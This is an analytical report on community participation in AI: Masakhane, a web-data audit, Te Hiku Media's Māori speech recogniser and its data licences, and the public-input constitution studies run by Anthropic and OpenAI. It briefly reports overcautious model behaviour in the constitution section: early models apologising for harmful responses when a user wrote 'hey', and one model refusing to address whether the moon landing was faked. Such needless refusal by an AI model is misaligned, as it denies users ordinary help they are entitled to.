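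These results cannot separate the effect of participation from the effect of having more data. Nekoto and colleagues present the project as an experiment, but it had no comparison group, and they judged its success by the number and variety of people, languages and publications. An outside team could have trained similar models on JW300. The amount of training text predicted performance on new subjects better than scores on religious text did. Researchers would have to train the same model on equal amounts of text, with and without the participants' own data, to isolate that data's contribution.

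Participation contributed more clearly to the choice of languages and to the human evaluation, which was the first for many of them. An outside team could have paid speakers to correct translations, but crowd-work platforms had few speakers of these languages.

### An audit of text from the web

Members of Masakhane also helped audit text that other developers had collected automatically. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The volunteers checked up to 100 random lines for each of 205 language samples from five large public datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences were usable. Much of the "Hawaiian" in one dataset, mC4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues also looked at JW300, where 48 of the 417 language labels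 were for sign languages but the texts were in other languages, mostly English or Spanish.

Developers had missed these problems partly because they tested their datasets mainly on widely used languages. In mC4, an average of 72% of sentences per language were correct. Weighting languages by size raises this average to 93%, because a few large languages with good text dominate the total.

The audit is weaker evidence that only speakers can find such errors. Where no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. To test this approach, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers label samples that speakers had already checked. In OSCAR, where the main question was whether the text was in the right language, 98% of the labels matched. In CCAligned, which pairs sentences with translations, non-speakers agreed with speakers on whether a pair was correct 79% of the time, and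 only 64% for Turkish. Knowing a language therefore seems to matter most when the text is fluent but wrong. One dataset, for example, paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

Automatic filtering was a poor substitute for people. On the worst CCAligned samples, a language-identification model raised the median share of sentences in the right language from 13.8% to 43.9%, but it also discarded about three quarters of the good sentences.

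Bad text probably also makes translation worse. Across 21 languages, one large model's translation quality correlated at 0.66 with the amount of data and at 0.73 with the estimated number of good sentences. But the difference is small, and a correlation cannot show how much cleaning the data would help.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, owned collectively by five iwi (tribes). According to its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, elders and other native speakers met in 2013 and confirmed its mission of nurturing the region's Māori language. It had recorded native speakers for decades, but transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2018 it set out to build a speech recogniser.

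Te Hiku asked people to read phrases aloud, so each recording already had matching text. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

*Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), a repost of an article by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how dance troupes, canoe-racing teams and other groups competed for a $5,000 prize in Te Hiku's campaign to collect recordings. Te Hiku also promised contributors that they would still own their recordings. Te Hiku credits trust for the campaign's success, which is plausible, but the campaign offered the prize and the promise together, so their effects cannot be separated.

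The recordings were enough to build what Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, call the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori. The usual measure for such systems is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system replaces, leaves out and adds, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours over the same period, and it switched to a newer type of network, so the improvement does not measure the effect of community control either.

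Leoni and colleagues give better evidence of what speakers contributed. One new version of the recogniser had a lower error rate, but when Te Hiku's language specialists read its transcripts, they found a fault that earlier versions did not have. People in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h" but write "wh". The new version sometimes spelled such words as they sounded, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. It also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can begin a sentence.

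The specialists accepted the second fault for the time being because the sentences remained grammatical, but they refused to release a model that could not handle the speech of its own region. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. The next version fixed the problem and had an even lower error rate.

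An error rate counts "haka mua" like any other mistake, so it could not show that the new version was failing the people it was for. Outside experts could have spotted the fault too, but Te Hiku's specialists had the power to stop the release. OpenAI, by contrast, released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

Te Hiku also built its own speech test, Te Taumata. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a public speech test made from translated Wikipedia sentences. They found grammatical errors, poor pronunciation by two of the four speakers, and a translation that described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Taumata has 37 speakers and includes recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, whose way of speaking the community most wants to preserve.

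As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on these four speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS does not suit their purpose. The errors they found support this view, but the recogniser may also have become more specialised in the kind of speech common in Te Hiku's archive. The same organisation chose the recordings for both training and testing, and Te Taumata favours Māori as spoken in the far north. A test with speakers from other regions, recorded by other people, would help distinguish these explanations. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026), discussing Akan, similarly argues that speech recognition needs testing for each setting and purpose because a single benchmark score is not enough.

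### Why Te Hiku restricts its data

Masakhane published its models and data, whereas Te Hiku decides who may use its recordings and for what. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and names its licences after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Kukutai (2024) reports that one of these licences, which covers the API for Te Hiku's speech tools, forbids using the API for surveillance, for tracking people or for building collections of Māori text or speech.

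These restrictions serve the project's goals. People contributed on the understanding that Te Hiku would look after their voices, and selling the recordings could make them unwilling to contribute again. Birhane and colleagues report the Māori argument that sharing the data would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future. Control also lets Te Hiku hold back a tool that damages the language, as it did with the faulty recogniser.

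Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private as well, so other companies' models are less likely to have trained on the answers, which was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified. However, outsiders cannot check the 10% error rate. An independent evaluator could test models on Te Taumata without publishing it, which would solve much of this problem.

The restrictions also leave less data for everyone else, including Māori developers outside Te Hiku, who have to ask for access or collect their own. A more serious risk, acknowledged in Te Hiku's history, is that people who withhold Indigenous knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own communities.

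Refusing to share data cannot stop a company from using other sources. According to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. That is more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign. A passage quoted in The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* shows that Te Hiku's staff were at first excited about adapting Whisper but were more concerned about where OpenAI had got the recordings. Te Hiku trained its own bilingual model from scratch on data it had permission to use. By restricting access to its data, Te Hiku protects recordings that are not on the open web and keeps its promise to contributors, but it cannot ensure that Māori people control speech recognition in their language.

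### Unpaid work, companies and representation

Both projects relied on unpaid work. Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers, and Te Hiku's $5,000 prize, about $16 per hour of recorded speech, went to a single group. But the contributors were working for their own languages, and they also benefited in other ways. More than ten Masakhane members went on to publish their own research, and Te Hiku's contributors kept the rights to their recordings. These benefits matter less to people who cannot afford to work for free.

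A language technology project can pay speakers and also give their community some control. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project involving Google that pays speakers, employs Indigenous staff and has an Indigenous advisory committee. Google does not own the recordings.

Companies can also profit from a community's work without supporting it. Birhane and colleagues warn that firms with more computing power could turn Masakhane's public data into products and become the main authority on African languages. Restrictions like Te Hiku's reduce this risk, but they would have made it harder for Masakhane's members to build on each other's work. Neither project is independent of large companies, since Masakhane received a grant from Google Cloud and Te Hiku uses NVIDIA's software. But a Māori treaty claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G funded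 Te Hiku's speech research, according to Mahelona's slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022).

Another criticism is that participants may not represent the community. Most of the 37 Masakhane members who answered a survey in 2020 were undergraduates, and an online project excludes people without internet access. Ten of the 13 speakers in the bilingual part of Te Taumata are men, because the recordings came from gatherings where men usually speak. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and plan to add more dialects. But adding speakers cannot settle a disagreement about whether the technology should exist. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru considers Māori voice recognition a form of colonisation even when Māori build it. Taiuru also criticises Māori who create new technical terms and do not share them. The five iwi can authorise Te Hiku to act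 for them, but not for all Māori.

Some benefits are also hard to measure. Birhane and colleagues argue that confidence, knowledge and social ties grow slowly, and that a cost-benefit analysis may make participation look wasteful because it cannot capture them. The available measures are crude. Nekoto and colleagues report that 86.5% of survey respondents (32 people, if all 37 answered the question) said Masakhane had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but members who had gained little may have been less likely to respond. Still, without a measure that could show a project had failed, nobody could distinguish real influence from the empty participation that Arnstein warned about. Decisions are easier to check than feelings of empowerment. For example, Te Hiku's specialists stopped a release even though the error rate supported going ahead.

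### The projects in 2026

Masakhane has expanded beyond translation with datasets for testing whether models can recognise names (2021) and parts of speech (2023) in African languages. Researchers were still citing both datasets in 2026.

Te Hiku has begun to share more, under conditions it sets. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) reports that it worked with other Indigenous communities to train models for their languages. In September 2024, New Zealand's public broadcaster announced that it would supply recordings to Te Hiku (RNZ, 2024). The conditions rule out making money from access to the recordings and require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names. Te Hiku also runs Papa Reo, a seven-year government-funded project to build a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can develop their own speech tools and keep control of their data.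 Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* described this as a plan in November 2025, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works for communities without a radio archive.

A May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, reposted by Telkom University as *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), reports that Te Hiku's recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. NVIDIA's page gives the same figures, so they may not be new measurements.

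Another project is a synthetic Māori voice that Keegan, a university researcher, has decided not to release publicly. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the model with the three iwi of Katipa, the speaker behind the voice. A Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which someone will have to pay for both.

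## Members of the public writing rules for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" in an experiment it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Unlike Te Hiku's language specialists, who could stop the release of a faulty speech recogniser, the participants had no power to stop a release.

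Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment produced a second list from the public's suggestions and compared a model trained on it with one trained on the original.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted off-topic statements. This screening probably over-represented people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed the bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of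 it never discuss it.

Participants used Polis, a platform on which people vote on each other's statements. They had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They think these made little difference, because mainly the first voters saw them.

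CIP alone moderated the statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Some removals were judgement calls. CIP removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for instance, because the model had no way to report anything. Participants may still have wanted such a rule, and a current model with access to email could follow it.

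Polis then looked for groups of people with similar opinions. A technique called principal components analysis placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002 because the published figures predate the removal of invalid participants.) Each statement received a score for consensus across the groups,

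GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 82% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.5.

The organisers also chose the cutoff. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95. This set the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more or fewer ideas, the public constitution would have been different.

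*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, cautions that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority spread across both. If a tenth of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.81 and pass, even if it mainly affected the people who objected.

The formula also leaves out statements that the groups disagree about. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither passed, so the public constitution did not settle the question, even though the choice of who decides matters most on questions like this.

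Researchers then split the accepted statements into ideas, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became a single principle. Merging stopped an idea from counting more just because many people had submitted it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic says that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

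About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

### How the principles entered the model

Training used AI feedback. For each prompt in a database, a grader model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons. The researchers also kept the original training text, settings and random seeds the same, so that only the constitution differed.

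The organisers also used the same prompts for both constitutions, which affected how much the public's principles could do. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" because some of those principles may not have been relevant to the prompts. For example, a principle about accessibility cannot help the grader choose between two responses that are equally accessible to a blind user.

The other decision was how much weight to give the harmlessness data, the part of the training that used the constitution. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, and the researchers fixed this by reducing that weight. The fix was sensible, but it meant that Anthropic's staff decided how much the public's rules would count relative to helpfulness.

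### What changed in the model

The table compares the two models. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last two rows are Elo scores, calculated from 500 comparisons by paid raters for each pair of models.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
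| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not measurably lower the model's scores in knowledge or mathematics, which removes one practical objection to using them. Participants proposed rules of conduct, such as showing respect, which were not expected to raise those scores.

The harmlessness gap favours Anthropic's constitution, but a lead of 22 Elo points means winning only about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it just barely significant, while Anthropic's earlier account reported no significant difference. (The published table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but the text treats a higher score as better.)

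The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, such as which of two people was bad at maths, and the test checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The public's model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories, and the difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

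The public model's lower score on BBQ does not establish that the public got what it asked for, even with the principle about disabilities. The researchers chose BBQ, and the participants did not say they wanted a lower score on it. Anthropic's constitution also discourages discrimination, so less bias would have counted as an improvement whoever had written the rules. A model can score well on such questions by declining to choose between the two people, and the public's model declined to give opinions more often. The comparison involved only one model per constitution. Training a third model on a reworded version of Anthropic's principles would have shown how much wording alone affects the score.

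The political results show that a standard measure can conflict with what people want from a model. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the public's constitution did not measurably change that balance. However, the model trained on it was two to three percentage points less similar to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often. If so, rules from a representative sample made the model's answers less like the public's, possibly because the participants wanted an impartial chatbot.

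Other evidence suggested more directly that the rules had an effect. The public's model explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out such contrasts, so the examples don't show how often the models differed. The public's model also tended to agree with its own principles when asked about them. This is even weaker evidence, because a model can endorse a rule and then break it.

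### How to tell whether the public's wishes counted

The raters in this experiment were not the participants, and they judged helpfulness and harmlessness in general. Researchers could also have shown the participants unlabeled answers from both models and asked which better followed the rules they had voted for. Reporting the results separately for the two opinion groups would have shown whether one group had lost out.

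It should also be possible to trace a participant's influence on the decisions that followed. The organisers published their data and code, so outsiders can follow a statement through the votes to its place in the constitution, but not from there to the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. One test would be to remove a principle, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes in the relevant situations.

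This experiment influenced a product, which matters more than influencing an experimental model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, the model's constitution included a principle from the experiment about respect for disability rights. However, Anthropic chose which principle to include.

Whether a sample is representative depends on who is affected, and Claude has users outside the United States. Even within the United States, the recruiting company could not balance the sample by race. The screening also excluded people with little interest in AI, who may still have to deal with a chatbot at work or when they contact a company. A representative sample of 1,000 includes only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis does not show whether people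 with disabilities supported the principles about them.

### OpenAI's study in 2025

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 English-reading participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

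The aim was to find where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI notes, the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect those preferences rather than the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

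Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study, describes one accepted change, which clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, provided that the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

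OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It agreed in principle to allow erotica for consenting adults, but deferred the change until it had better safeguards.

There is a good argument for both decisions. Participants judged each case on its own, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message may not have considered what millions of them could do to an election. But OpenAI did not present that argument to the participants to see whether it changed their minds. It also acknowledges that it did not check the final wording of its proposals with them.

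Anthropic's experiment used the public's statements as the whole constitution of a model built for research. OpenAI's participants could affect the rules for widely used products, but only through proposals that other people wrote and OpenAI could reject.

### Who has the final say in 2026

Neither company has described giving the public a binding role since then. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour and says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but mentions no public vote. In March, Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users wanted from AI. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, such research feeds into changes to Claude. The consultation was much larger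 than the one in 2023, but users did not draft or vote on rules. Lawfare considers it an open question whether outside examiners will have meaningful authority to amend the constitution.

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Many changes have followed public feedback, but the account describes no obligation to act on it. OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

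### Legitimacy or consultation without power

One argument for these exercises is that, without them, a small number of developers would choose the values of systems that much of the world uses. CIP argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate. Huang and colleagues argue that people who disagree about values may still accept rules if everyone had an equal chance to speak and vote on them. Written principles also help because the public can read and dispute them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts them with the opaque choices of crowd workers who compare answers.

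The case against is that participants had an equal vote only on the questions the companies put to them. They did not decide whether to build the model, which uses to allow or when to release it, and the companies could ignore their answers. This is close to Arnstein's warning about participation without a transfer of power. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover governance decisions and could distract from them. According to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. At present, OpenAI would set those weights.

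The second case better describes who holds power in 2026. The first may still be right that consultation makes the rules more acceptable, but neither study tested this. One way to test it would be to ask people who had not taken part whether they trusted the resulting rules more.

Making the results binding would create its own problems. The 1,002 Americans were not elected, each voted on only some of the statements, and a rule that sounds harmless in one sentence can be dangerous in a product. A company could give public input some force without letting the public write the whole document. It could promise in advance to adopt every proposal that passes a published threshold or explain publicly why it refused. OpenAI gave reasons for the two proposals it set aside, but it mentioned no such promise in its account of the study.
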